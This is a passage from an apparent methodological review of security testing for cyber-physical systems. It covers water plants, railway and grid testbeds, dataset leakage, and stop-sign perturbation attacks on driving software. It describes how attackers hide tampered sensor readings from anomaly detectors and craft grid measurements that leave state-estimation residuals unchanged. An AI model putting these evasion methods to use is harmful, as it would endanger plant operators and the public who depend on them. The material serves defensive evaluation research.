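Randomness in training comes mostly from the starting parameters and the order of the data, and it can affect how easily an attack misleads the model. Fixing the seed removes much of this variation, but a graphics processor may still add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which slightly changes the rounding. Training repeats such additions so many times that these tiny differences can grow. The studies by Osikowicz and colleagues and by Amini and colleagues used models that were already trained, so their flakiness rates don't include variation from training.

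An attack often involves random choices too, such as where its search for a perturbation begins. In a flaky simulator, trying many perturbations and keeping the best can also make an ineffective attack look successful. Suppose a scenario fails 10% of the time without an attack, and an attacker tries 50 perturbations that have no effect. The chance that at least one run fails, leading the search to report a success, is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. The remedy is to test the selected perturbation, unchanged, in new runs after the search.

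Each source can be measured by varying it alone.

| Source | Keep fixed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Model, perturbation, scenario | Nothing (repeat the run) |
| Training | Data, attack method and its seed, scenario | Training seed |
| Attack's search | Model, scenario | Search seed |

For the last two, the team needs several simulator runs at each seed, or it will mistake the simulator's variation for an effect of the seed. A reasonable experiment might train five models, search for an attack on each from four seeds, and run every resulting attack ten times. That gives 200 attacked runs but only five trained models, and the number of models matters most for a claim that a training method produces models that resist attacks.

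The software under test can be random even when the simulator is not. Valle and colleagues studied an elevator system made by Orona. Its simulator was deterministic, but its dispatching program used a randomised search to assign elevators to passengers, so the same day of passenger traffic could produce different waiting times. Fixing the program's seed would make the test repeatable but would hide variation that real passengers experience.

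### Exact repetition or a distribution

Some researchers would prefer a simulator that always repeats exactly. Chance and colleagues call building one for self-driving cars an ambitious goal, because the simulator would have to control every source of randomness and the order in which the processors work. With such a simulator, an engineer can replay a crash to look for its cause. If an attacked run differs from a clean one, the attack must be the reason, so a single pair of runs is enough to show that the attack changed the outcome in that situation.

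Running a deterministic scenario thirty times gives the same result each time, so it doesn't show how often an attack would work. The car may have crashed only because a lorry was in the next lane, and it might have escaped if the lorry had started two metres further back. In a deterministic simulation, an attacker can also tune a perturbation to the exact images the camera will record, which nobody could do on a real road.

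The alternative is to accept the variation and report how the results are distributed over many runs. This is the only option with a simulator that cannot reproduce a run, and it is much better than reporting a single run. But the variation in CARLA depends partly on how busy the computer is, which has no counterpart in traffic, so the distribution does not represent the range of situations on a road.

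Ideally, the simulator repeats exactly for a given seed, and the seeds deliberately vary conditions such as traffic and weather. The team runs each seed once with the attack and once without, and reports the results over all the seeds. Pairing the runs also makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose 21 of 30 seeds lead to a collision with the attack and 9 do without it, and those 9 are among the 21. The attack then caused a collision in 12 seeds and prevented none. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all 12 going the same way would be 2 × 0.5¹², which gives a p-value of about 0.0005. The same counts from unpaired runs would give a p-value of about 0.004.

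MetaDrive's runs are nearly repeatable, but its world has no pedestrians and few obstacles. CARLA has pedestrians, more obstacles and realistic camera images, which make it more useful for studying attacks on perception. Until CARLA's runs are reliably repeatable, researchers who use it will need many clean runs alongside the attacked ones.

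## Physical plants and hardware in the loop

Repeated simulator runs show how much the results vary, but not whether the simulator behaves like the system it represents. Checking that requires real equipment. Some researchers connect a few real devices to a simulated plant, a setup called hardware in the loop. Others build a complete small-scale plant with real pumps, wires or wheels. Most of the experiments below attacked conventional controllers, so any conclusions about learned components are partly inference.

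### What real equipment adds

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small rugged computers that run much industrial equipment, repeat a short cycle of reading sensors, running a program and setting outputs. A command that arrives just after the reading has to wait for the next cycle. A flood of network traffic may slow one model of controller and crash another. *Evaluating the Effects of Cyber-Attacks on Cyber Physical Systems*, by Potteiger, Emfinger and colleagues, gives the way an attack's effects depend on the platform as a main reason for using hardware, especially to study code injection and flooding attacks.

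Real sensors are also noisy, which helps an attacker hide, so a simulation with unrealistically clean sensors makes a detector look better than it is. Suppose a detector checks whether a reading is more than three standard deviations from its expected value, and an attacker shifts every reading by two. If the noise follows a normal distribution, only about 16% of the shifted readings cross the threshold. If the detector raises an alarm only after five such readings in a row, the chance that any given five all cross is about one in 10,000. With a simulated level sensor whose standard deviation is 1 millimetre, this attacker can falsify the level by 2 millimetres. With a real sensor whose standard deviation is 5 millimetres, the same attack can falsify it by 10 millimetres.

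Many plants have *interlocks*, devices or rules that stop equipment when conditions become dangerous, such as a switch that turns off a pump when the pressure gets too high. In a simulation without them, an attack can appear to burst a pipe when it would only shut down the real plant. Gardiner, Craggs and colleagues (2019), in *Oops I Did it Again*, demonstrated an attack on a water treatment rig at the University of Bristol. The attackers entered through a cloud platform and a doctored PDF manual, then disabled the over-pressure protection and increased the pump speed to reach an unsafe state.

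Gardiner and colleagues prefer complete physical processes to hardware in the loop because they consider mathematical models of sensors and actuators too inaccurate. This is reasonable for a water filter that fits in a laboratory, but a railway network is too large to build there, so teams that study trains have to simulate most of the system.

### Real controllers and simulated trains

Vanderbilt and NIST worked together on three railway setups. Potteiger and colleagues describe the first, and Neema, Koutsoukos and colleagues describe the other two in *Simulation Testbed for Railway Infrastructure Security and Resilience Evaluation*.

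| | Delayed commands | Washington Metro | NIST crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Embedded boards acting as signals, track switches and network devices | Embedded boards acting as signal controllers | A commercial PLC, an industrial network switch and two sensors |
| Simulated | Trains and track | Trains, track and wireless messages | Trains |
| Attacks reported | Commands held back for 20 minutes; two track switches disabled | False messages to a track switch; a flood of messages to a signal | None |
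| Measured | How late each train arrived | Speed, fuel, waiting time and distance | No attack results |

None of the three contained a learned component.

In the first setup, each of 24 components ran on its own board. The attacker intercepted the commands to two signals and a track switch and passed them on 20 minutes late. Only trains 1 and 3 arrived on time. Trains 4 and 5 lost extra time because they were behind train 2, which the attack had held up. In a second experiment, the attacker also disabled two other track switches, and trains 2 to 5 could never reach their destinations. Their reported delays were limited only because the experiment ended after 200 minutes, so a count of stranded trains would have been a better measure.

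Train 6 was late in the first experiment but on time in the second, even though the second attack included the first. The stranded trains may no longer have been in Train 6's way. Potteiger and colleagues do not explain the difference, and they report one result per train, so it could also be due to chance.

A pure simulation would probably have shown the same trains arriving late. A delay of 20 minutes is far longer than any delay the boards could add, and the researchers disabled the switches by changing settings in the experiment's model.

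The Washington experiment made more use of the hardware, because the flood of messages overwhelmed a real board. A train travelling from Reston in Virginia to Greenbelt in Maryland first took a longer route south of the city because of the false messages, then waited at the flooded signal. This train, the worst affected, arrived about 1,500 seconds late. Both attacks took place in the same run, so it is unclear how much delay each would have caused alone. The board was a general-purpose one running Ubuntu Linux, so its failure is weak evidence of how much traffic a commercial signal controller can withstand.

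Researchers could answer that question better with the NIST crossing. Its PLC calculates a train's position and speed from sensor readings, then sets the barrier and warning signal, which the testbed represents as simple analogue outputs. The hardware runs in real time, so an hour of train traffic takes an hour to test. Neema and colleagues describe the crossing in detail but report no attack on it.

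### Repeating a physical experiment

Physical experiments are hard to repeat because someone has to return every part to its starting position. In *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems From Theory to Testbeds and Validation* (2017), Rubio-Hernan, Rodolfo-Mejias and Garcia-Alfaro dealt with this by using a very small plant and automating the runs. The plant was a Lego car whose controller constantly adjusted its speed and checked its distance from an obstacle. Scripts started the devices and launched the attacks. The team ran each attack 75 times, which took about four hours per attack.

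The controller added a small random signal, called a *watermark*, to its commands. A detector predicted how the car should respond and raised an alarm if the sensor readings repeatedly differed from the prediction. An attacker who replays old readings cannot reproduce the response to a new watermark. Two stronger attackers intercepted traffic, used it to fit a model of the car, and then cancelled the watermark's effect in the false readings.

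| Attack | Detection ratio | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed readings | 40% | 18.8 seconds |
| False readings from a simpler model of the car | 18% | 10.2 seconds |
| False readings from a more elaborate model | 12% | 6.1 seconds |

The order of the detection ratios matched the theory and earlier simulations. But replay was supposed to be easy to detect, so a detection ratio of 40% is disappointing. Rubio-Hernan and colleagues suggest that the accuracy and resolution of the sensors may be the cause. They could have tested this by measuring the sensors' noise and adding it to the simulation.

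The average detection times are misleading by themselves because they leave out the attacks that succeeded. The attack that the detector missed most often has the shortest detection time, because the detector tended to catch the stronger attackers at the start, before they had synchronised their false readings with the car.

The detector used a conventional filter with a model of the car, so the target had no learned component. Only the attackers fitted their models to data.

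### Two water plants in Singapore

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) is a full physical plant. iTrust, a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, says on its *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page that it opened the plant in March 2015 with money from the defence ministry and guidance from the national water agency. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues) gives the plant's output as five gallons of filtered water a minute. A separate PLC controls each of the plant's six stages (Mathur and Tippenhauer, *SWaT*, 2016).

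A plant like this needs no coupling software to close the loop. If an attacker falsifies a tank's level reading and the controller runs a pump too long, the real level and the flow to the next stage both change. According to Mathur and Tippenhauer, SWaT's uses include testing defences and attack detectors and studying how failures in one control system affect another that depends on it. WADI, the centre's water distribution testbed, extends the work to the pipes and tanks that carry treated water to consumers.

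Researchers have used both plants to test learned components, mainly anomaly detectors. In *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection*, Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019) used machine learning to derive *invariants* from the plants' operating logs. An invariant is a rule that always holds in normal operation, for example that a tank's level does not fall while its inlet is open and its outlet pump is off. Other researchers have trained neural networks on recordings that iTrust distributes. But a detector that only reads a log cannot affect the plant. Testing it in closed loop would mean running it live and letting its alarms stop a pump or change the operators' decisions.

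Running a real plant also takes a lot of upkeep. At Bristol, the water in the treatment rig stays at about 22°C, so the team has to replace it and run the rig regularly to keep *Legionella* bacteria from growing. Filters in the air valves rusted and stopped the system from filling properly. The team had planned to document the testbed as they built it, but almost entirely stopped when deadlines tightened. Missing documentation makes an experiment harder to reproduce, because another team needs to know which valve or controller was in place at the time.

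Slow changes in a plant can also be mistaken for the effect of an attack. Suppose a clogging filter reduces the flow by 0.1% of its original value with every run. A team that does 30 clean runs and then 30 attacked ones will find an average difference of 3%, even if the attack does nothing. If the team alternates clean and attacked runs, the difference falls to 0.1%. Alternating takes longer because the team has to undo the attack each time, but a team with only one plant has no second unit to compare it with.

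### One attack in co-simulation and in a laboratory

*AI-based Attacker Models for Enhancing Multi-Stage Cyberattack Simulations in Smart Grids* (Sen, Pohl and colleagues, 2024) directly compared a co-simulated grid with a physical laboratory. Both contained *terminal units*, which pass measurements and commands between a control centre and electrical equipment. In the co-simulation, containers acted as the terminal units and a power simulator calculated the power flows. In the laboratory, software terminal units ran on small physical computers connected to real electrical equipment.

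The attacker was an automated program built with Caldera, an open-source tool for imitating cyberattacks. It chose from the steps that earlier steps had made possible. For example, it could scan the network, guess the password of a device it found, and install an agent that waited for instructions. Sen and colleagues ran three versions of the attack, in which the program sent back a list of the files on an infected machine, altered control commands, or cut the infected devices' network connections.

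Most steps ran in the laboratory without configuration changes. The team only had to recompile the program installed on the target, because the laboratory's terminal units used a different type of processor. This is good evidence that simulated attacks can transfer to hardware, at least for attacks that rely on weak passwords and standard network tools. Attacks that depend on precise timing or on a flaw in one device may transfer less easily.

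The attack also had a similar effect on power flows in the co-simulation and the laboratory. Before the attack, the control centre balanced local generation against local demand. Once the attacker cut the network, the centre's commands no longer arrived, and the power drawn through the substation followed the local load. This happened exactly on schedule in the co-simulation, but the timing varied in the laboratory because people had to start the components by hand. Sen and colleagues compare the power curves visually and give no numerical measure of the difference.

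The network traffic differed much more. The table shows the number of packets that carried control messages and remote logins.

| Scenario | Control messages, laboratory | Control messages, co-simulation | Remote logins, laboratory | Remote logins, co-simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 510 | 956 | 811 | 0 |
| Commands altered | 542 | 1,008 | 2,743 | 926 |
| Network cut | 280 | 500 | 1,744 | 818 |

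The laboratory recorded 811 login packets when no attack was running, because the researchers logged in to start the terminal units. Such packets partly hid the attacker's password guessing. The network switch also added its own messages to some recordings but not others. Some of the devices' first exchanges were missing because they happened before the recording began.

Sen and colleagues point out that terminal units in a working grid would not produce all the login traffic recorded in the laboratory. Some of the laboratory's noise was therefore unrealistic, and the co-simulation was too clean, so neither recording is a reliable guide to normal traffic at a utility. Sen and colleagues also conclude that the co-simulation is more consistent between runs, but they give only one packet count per scenario, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

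Despite the paper's title, the grid contained no learned component, and the attacker followed predefined steps. The team also asked three language models to write new attack steps, but the code they produced needed correction. The models were small, openly available and run on a consumer graphics card, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

### What the difference would do to a learned detector

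Based on the packet counts, a detector trained in one environment could fail in the other. If it learned a threshold for login packets halfway between the normal run and the weaker attack, training in the co-simulation would set the threshold at 409, and the detector would raise a false alarm on the laboratory's normal run. Training in the laboratory would set it at about 1,278, and the detector would miss both of the co-simulated attacks in the table.

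Relative changes transfer better in this case. Cutting the network reduced the number of control messages by 45% in the laboratory and 48% in the co-simulation, compared with normal operation in the same environment. A detector based on that drop might work in both. It would not catch altered commands, which changed the number of messages by only about 5% or 6%. One recording per scenario is not enough to set real thresholds, but the example suggests that a team should collect clean data from the physical system before trusting a detector trained in simulation.

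To measure the gap between simulation and laboratory results, a team would run the same trained model in both environments, with and without the attack. For example, if a hypothetical forecaster's error rises from 2% to 8% under attack in simulation and from 5% to 9% in the laboratory, the attack adds six percentage points in simulation but only four in the laboratory. Comparing only the attacked runs, at 8% and 9%, would miss this difference. The team should compare the attack's effect on the plant in the same way.

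*CPSim* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolbox that makes it easier to compare simulated and real plants, because users can replace the simulated plant with a real one. In a demonstration on a small four-wheeled vehicle, false sensor readings pushed the vehicle off course, and a recovery controller then brought it to the side of the track. One of the toolbox's recovery methods fits a simple model to data from the system, which makes it close to a learned component, but Liu and colleagues do not say whether the vehicle used it. They also do not measure how the vehicle's behaviour differed from the simulation.

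### Containment

A security testbed runs real attack code, which can damage the testbed or spread beyond it. In a master's thesis on testbed design, Talukder (2023) argues that security testbeds therefore need a different architecture from ordinary ones. The danger is greatest in exercises where a red team attacks and a blue team defends, because the organisers do not know in advance everything the attackers will try.

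Talukder also treats isolation as a condition for valid results. If two teams share a network and one floods it while the other measures how an attack delays commands, the second team's measurements will include delays caused by the flood. Simultaneous experiments therefore need separate networks and storage. Where they must share a resource, an access policy can specify what each experiment may do. For example, it might let both read the time from a common clock but prevent either from sending commands to the other's controllers.

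The Bristol team keeps its testbed off the university network. Authorised partners connect through a single gateway, which can limit them to one process. Only designated computers may connect from inside, and the team regularly wipes the maintenance laptops among them. Most of the testbed's computers have no internet access, so the team has to bring in software updates on clean USB sticks. This is awkward, but the isolation is justified because the testbed's files include working attacks.

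Network isolation does not protect people standing next to the equipment. The Bristol team had three pressure release valves fitted to its water rig, set to open 0.2 bar above the normal safety cutoff. The valves are mechanical, so they still work after an attacker has disabled the digital alarm. They also prevent the team from testing what happens at much higher pressures. Researchers have to study the damage from such pressures in simulation or on parts they are willing to destroy.

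Beginners at Bristol practise on simulated processes and a tabletop conveyor. Every research project must pass a trial on a simpler setup before it runs on the main testbed. These steps protect expensive equipment and catch ordinary programming errors, which can do as much damage as a deliberate attack.

After an attack, the team has to return everything to a known state. This is fairly easy for virtual computers, which can restart from a stored copy. Controllers need their original programs and settings restored, and tanks, valves and sensors need checking by hand. A run without an attack is a useful test of the recovery, because a result outside the usual range means something has not recovered. A detector that keeps learning during operation also needs restoring, or false readings from one experiment will become part of its training data for the next.

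## Recorded data from testbeds

Many researchers who study attacks on industrial plants test their detectors on sensor readings or network traffic downloaded from a team that recorded them on a testbed. Conti, Donadel and Turrin (2021) explain in *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* that such recordings rarely come from working plants because attacks could damage equipment that people depend on, and companies worry that the data would reveal trade secrets or weaknesses. Testbed recordings avoid both problems and let many groups compare their detectors on the same data.

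### How a team makes a recording

The team first runs the plant without attacks for long enough to capture its usual patterns. It then carries out scripted attacks, notes when each starts and stops, and labels every row of the log as normal or attacked. Goh and colleagues ran the SWaT water treatment plant continuously for 11 days and launched no attacks in the first seven. The plant started empty, so the earliest "normal" rows show it filling, and a detector trained on them learns the start-up as well as ordinary operation.

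*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) uses two other recordings. The WADI recording, from a water distribution plant, covers 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 attacks. The researchers used 82 of its sensors, each read once a second. BATADAL comes from a simulated water network and was used in a detection competition in 2016 and 2017. It has a year of normal operation, 14 attacks and 43 sensors. Erba and colleagues used readings taken every 15 minutes, so a short attack may leave no trace in them. Three of the five attacks they later ran on the real WADI plant lasted four minutes or less.

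Tests on recorded data are always open-loop, so neither a new detector's alarms nor a new attack can change what the plant does. For example, a researcher can edit the recorded level of a tank, but the controller's recorded actions will still be responses to the true level. This limitation matters less for an attack that only deceives the people watching the plant.

### Hiding an attack from the detector

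Erba and colleagues studied that kind of deception. Their attacker has already disturbed the plant and tries to hide this by changing readings as they travel from the controllers to the control room. The control room only monitors, so the false readings do not change what the plant does next.

The detector is an autoencoder, like the one that guarded the load forecaster, but it has a single threshold for the whole plant. If xᵢ is the reading of sensor i and x̂ᵢ is the autoencoder's reproduction of it, the detector calculates the average squared error over all n sensors:

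ε = (1/n) Σ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)²

The threshold is the value that ε exceeded in 0.5% of the training data. The detector raises an alarm when the average of ε over the latest time steps is above this threshold. Before any concealment, its *recall*, the share of attacked time steps that it flagged, was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI.

The attackers used three methods. In the replay attack, they sent old readings from a normal day. In the iterative attack, which assumes full knowledge of the detector, they found the sensor with the largest error, tried other values from that sensor's normal range, kept the best, and repeated this until ε fell below the threshold or the attempts ran out. In the learned attack, which needs no access to the detector, they trained a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal readings and used it to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones.

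Real attackers often control only part of a plant, so Erba and colleagues also limited how many sensors the attacker could change. The table gives the detector's recall after concealment. For the rows with 20 or four sensors, they chose the sensors that suited the attacker best.

| Sensors the attacker can change | Replay | Iterative | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, all 43 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
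| BATADAL, best 20 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| BATADAL, those on one controller | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI, all 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI, best 20 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| WADI, best four | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| WADI, those on one controller | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Replaying earlier readings from 20 sensors made the attack easier to detect, because they did not match the current readings from the other sensors. But replaying readings from four WADI sensors, or from the BATADAL sensors on one controller, lowered the detector's recall. Erba and colleagues' figures therefore do not support their conclusion that replay raises recall whenever the attacker controls less than 95% of the sensors.

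The iterative attack on WADI is the more worrying result because four of the 82 sensors were enough to hide most of the attacked time steps. But it may be hard to carry out in time, since each step took 0.60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.41, and some steps probably took longer than the one second between readings. The learned attack took about five milliseconds. It also worked against two other types of neural network, reducing their recall from 0.63 to 0.12 and from 0.67 to 0.18 when the attacker controlled every sensor.

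Erba and colleagues then installed the detector on the real WADI plant and repeated five of the recorded attacks. It caught four of them, but none when the attacker concealed them. The test shows that the concealment method is fast enough for a live plant, but not whether it would work for an attacker with limited access, because this attacker could change every sensor reading. The detector also raised two ten-minute false alarms in seven hours without attacks, a rate of about seven a day.

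### Whether the false readings obey the physics

Sensor readings can pass a detector and still be physically impossible. For example, if a tank with a floor area of 10 square metres receives 10 litres per second more than it releases, it gains 9 cubic metres of water in 15 minutes and its level rises by 90 centimetres. If an attacker reports a constant level but leaves the flow readings unchanged, this simple calculation shows that the readings are inconsistent.

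The iterative attack keeps each reading within its own normal range, but the algorithm does not compare levels with flows or one second's readings with the next. The learned attack does somewhat better because it picks up correlations from normal data and its designers added a few corrections, such as setting a pump's speed to zero when the pump is off. Erba and colleagues judged physical consistency by whether the readings evaded the detectors. They did not check the readings against a hydraulic model or against invariants like those that Feng and colleagues derived from the plants' logs. It is therefore unclear how many of the concealed attacks would pass a simple water-balance check.

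An attacker who knows the physics can satisfy such checks deliberately. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, simulate this on a power grid. Grid operators estimate the state x of the network (the voltage angles at its nodes) from more measurements z than they strictly need. In the simplified linear model, z = Hx + e, where the matrix H describes the grid and e is noise. The operator finds the estimate x̂ that fits best and looks for bad data in the residual, z − Hx̂. An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by c adds Hc to the measurements. The best-fitting estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the residual becomes

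(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is exactly what it was before. In the simulation, a detector that combined these residuals with network features flagged 6% of such attacks, no more than its false alarm rate. The attacker needs complete knowledge of the grid, however. Partial knowledge produced large, inconsistent changes that were easier to detect than a naive attack on a single line.

Hoque and colleagues also tested whether the estimated state matched the patterns that normal loads produce. On a 14-node grid, this test caught all 50 attacks even when the attacker moved an angle by only 0.02 degrees per step, while a test for sudden changes caught 10%. On a 118-node grid, at the same rate of change, the pattern test caught 48% and the sudden-change test caught 14%. The loads were synthetic, and the attacker did not try the obvious way to evade the pattern test, which is to alter many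 nodes together to imitate normal loads.

### Attacks missing from the training data

The autoencoders that Erba and colleagues attacked had learned only from normal data. Many other detectors also train on labelled attacks, and their published detection rates often exceed 99%. In *A False Sense of Security?* (2022), Kus, Wolsing and colleagues suspected that these detectors had memorised the attacks and would miss new ones.

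Kus and colleagues tested a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network on recorded traffic from a laboratory gas pipeline. The recording contains 274,628 network packets, about 22% of which belong to attacks of 35 types in seven categories. They removed one category at a time from the training data and measured how much of that category each detector still found.

For commands that changed the pipeline's settings, the random forest's recall fell from 97.8% to 2.2% (the abstract gives 3.2% as the lowest figure). For commands that switched equipment to a different state, the neural network's recall fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. Two of the three detectors still found almost every attack that misused function codes, the numbers that tell a device what to do, probably because the remaining training data contained other attacks with codes that never occur in normal operation. Precision,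 the share of alarms that are real, barely changed in these tests, so reporting only precision would hide the drop in recall.

One set of attacks sent random pressure readings. Two variants used absurd values, such as zero or 6.9 × 10³¹, and the detectors recognised them without being trained on them. The detectors mostly missed a third variant, whose values, such as 7.52, looked ordinary. However, a random forest trained only on the third variant could also detect the other two. A detector trained on a recording full of crude attacks may therefore learn very little about subtle ones.

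These results are strong evidence against assuming that a high score on known attacks carries over to new ones, but they cover only three detectors and one pipeline. Kus and colleagues wanted to include more detectors, but nobody they contacted supplied code, and their own versions of four others did not reproduce the published results. The results also do not apply to detectors trained only on normal data, which have no attacks to memorise. Earlier work cited by Kus and colleagues found that such detectors generally detect fewer attacks and raise more false alarms.

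### Errors that security papers share

The problem extends well beyond pipelines. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from four leading security conferences for ten common errors, with two reviewers for each paper. They found at least three of the errors in every paper.

The most common error was *sampling bias*, in which the data do not represent the real problem. It was at least partly present in 90% of the papers. The reviewers found *data snooping* in 73%, meaning that training used information that would not be available in practice. More than half had an unsuitable threat model, tested only in the laboratory or used misleading performance measures. The papers discussed only 22% of the errors found in them.

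The percentages depend partly on judgement. Arp and colleagues surveyed the papers' authors, and the 49 who replied agreed with the findings 63% of the time on average. The papers cover computer security in general, from malware to website fingerprinting, so the rates may differ for industrial detectors.

Another of the ten errors, the *base rate fallacy*, is especially relevant to recordings because they contain far more attacks than real plants experience. Suppose a detector flags 99% of attack packets and 1% of normal ones. On a recording in which 22% of packets are attacks, about 97% of its alarms are real. In a plant where one packet in 10,000 belongs to an attack, only about 1% of the same detector's alarms are real.

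### How leakage inflates a score

Data snooping often happens when researchers divide a recording into training and test data. Machine learning researchers call it *data leakage* when information from the test data gets into training, which can be hard to notice.

Suppose an attack on a water plant lasts 20 hours, the log has one row per hour, and pump 3 happens to be out for repair the whole time. The researcher shuffles all the rows and puts 80% into the training set. There is about a 99% chance that the attack will be split between the training and test sets. If a row from the middle of the attack is in the test set, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that the row before or after it is in the training set. The detector can score very well by learning that rows with pump 3 off are attacks, but it will fail on the next attack, when pump 3 is running.

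Hoque and colleagues measured how much the split between training and test data affects a classifier's score, using a public recording of network traffic and electrical measurements from a smart grid. The recording contains normal operation and five kinds of attack, and they cut it into 1,529 half-second windows. They trained a random forest to tell the six classes apart and scored it by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and weights all classes equally.

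| Split | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Windows shuffled at random | 0.96 |
| Unbroken blocks of time | 0.93 |
| Train on the past, test on the next block, at eight cut-off points | 0.88 |
| Train on the first 75% of each class, test on the rest | 0.80 |

Keeping neighbouring windows together lowered the score by only 0.03. Hoque and colleagues attribute this part of the drop to leakage and most of the drop to *drift*, meaning that the data changed over time. The fall in the score at later cut-off points supports them, because the forest had more training data there and should have done better. But the estimate for leakage is rough, since the score for unbroken blocks had a standard deviation of 0.06. Each class also has between 204 and 352 windows, less than three minutes of data, so what they call drift may simply be an attack moving from one stage to the next.

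The choice of split also changed which model looked best. A neural network that read five windows at a time led with 0.99 on shuffled data but fell to 0.87, slightly behind the random forest, when tested on data recorded after its training data. It probably benefited most from training on near-copies of the test windows in the shuffled split.

The team that made the recording captured each class in a separate session, so a model can recognise the session by its background traffic. None of the four splits fixes this more basic flaw. The forest relied most on the number of packets and their total length, which could reflect either the attack or the session. Hoque and colleagues therefore treat even their lower scores as an upper limit on how well a model can tell the attacks apart.

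Hoque and colleagues used several testbeds but left to future work the question of whether a detector trained on one works on another. They used the simulated grids to study physically consistent attacks, and a separate recording of substation traffic to study what can be learned from network data. On that traffic, a detector found 98% of attacks that blocked reports but only 11% of those that changed a reported value. The detector read only the packets' headers, and the false values were in the contents, so no choice of model could have made up for the missing data.

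### Rules for using a recording

Researchers should split recorded data into training and test sets by episode or by plant. All rows from one attack should go in the same set, along with the normal operation around it. Scaling factors and thresholds should be calculated from the training set alone. Researchers should also count episodes as well as rows. The five attacks in the live WADI test lasted 39 minutes in total, and one of them lasted 22 minutes. A detector that caught only that one would find 56% of the attacked time but only one of the five attacks. Even a detector that caught all 15 attacks in the WADI recording could miss up to about 18% of similar attacks, by the calculation used earlier for runs without a crash.

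Splitting the data by plant is a harder test. Two plants rarely have the same sensors, so a team usually has to retrain the detector for the second one. The team can still choose the design and all the settings at the first plant, keep them unchanged while retraining on normal data from the second, and check whether the method works there.

Conti and colleagues found no agreed way to test detectors on testbed recordings. Some teams score each attack separately and others score the whole dataset, so their results are not comparable. Arp and colleagues often could not rule out data snooping because a paper did not explain how its data was split. Publishing the time ranges in the training and test sets along with the code would let others repeat the test and look for leakage.

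Both the labels and the data need versioning. A label depends on when the team considers an attack over. Suppose an attacker overfills a tank for 10 minutes, the level takes another 30 to return to normal, and a detector sounds an alarm for all 40. The detector's precision is 25% if the label ends when the attacker stops, and 100% if it ends when the tank recovers. The readings can change too. In the original BATADAL attack data, the organisers had concealed some readings by hand, so Erba and colleagues generated the attacks again without the concealment. A score "on BATADAL" can therefore refer to either version.

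Holding out a whole type of attack from training is often a better test of a detector than removing a single attack, because a near-copy of a single attack may remain. Kus and colleagues found that the pipeline detectors could still find most individual attacks on the pipeline's settings when each was left out of training, but not when the whole category was left out. The official categories do not always group similar attacks together. A better way to group attacks is to train the detector on one at a time and check which others it finds.

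A recording with only one session per attack cannot meet the first of these rules, however researchers split it. The testbed team has to repeat each attack in several sessions, mix different attacks and normal operation in each session, and vary their order.

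## Attacks on driving systems in simulation and on the road

A recording of sensor data cannot show what a vehicle would have done after its image recogniser made a mistake. Researchers who study self-driving cars have come closest to finding out, using one kind of attack in which the attacker sticks a printed pattern on a stop sign so that the recogniser misses it. They have tested such signs on the recogniser alone, in simulated driving systems, and on cars sold to the public. Most of this work comes from one group at the University of California, Irvine, so the three kinds of test are not independent checks.

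### How few studies tested the whole system

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 53 papers on the security of learned components in self-driving vehicles. They counted 54 attacks and nine defences, and found system-level tests for only 16 of these 63. Of the attacks on camera-based object recognition, the most studied target, 7% had such tests. In comparable surveys, all the attack papers on drones and 94% of those on speech recognition included system-level tests.

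Cost explains much of the difference. A self-driving test vehicle costs about $250,000, and a team also needs a site where it can crash safely. Simulation is much cheaper, but someone still has to modify the simulator to show a doctored sign or feed in false sensor data.

Shen and colleagues proposed a shared platform called PASS to spare each team this work. It connects driving software to a simulator through a bridge that can change the data passing between them. A researcher can place altered objects in the simulated street, tamper with a sensor or swap a software component. PASS then measures collisions and traffic violations.

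*SoK* demonstrates PASS by testing three ways of hiding a stop sign in 45 combinations of speed, lighting and weather. The ShapeShifter attack hid the sign in more than 90% of images taken within 10 metres, but the simulated car ran the stop line only at 10 mph. The other two attacks never caused a violation. According to the project's website, the team could not reproduce one of those two, so they made the recogniser fail at random, at the rates published by the attack's inventors.

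Shen and colleagues also drove towards a printed ShapeShifter sign 20 times and compared the recogniser's confidence with its confidence in one simulated approach. The average correlation was 0.75, which they consider sufficient for security tests. But correlation only measures whether the real and simulated confidence rise and fall together. If the simulated confidence were always 0.3 lower than the real one, the correlation would be perfect, yet the recogniser might miss the simulated sign and detect the real one.

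### What became of PASS

Shen and colleagues promised to release the whole platform as open source. Li and co-authors (2022) presented it as a prototype in a workshop paper and called on other researchers to help build it. The platform does not seem to have become the common infrastructure they hoped for. The project's website lists the code as "available soon" and offers a repository to invited collaborators, while others have to ask for access.

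Outsiders used an early version of PASS in a hacking competition with more than 100 teams. All five winning teams found it helpful, although two asked for an online service because it needed so much computing power. PASS also depends on the upkeep of other software, including a driving simulator called SVL. *CES Community Demo #2* (2025), a news post from the open-source driving project Autoware, credits one researcher with maintaining a key dependency of SVL so that others can keep using it.

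### Signs that the recogniser missed and the car obeyed

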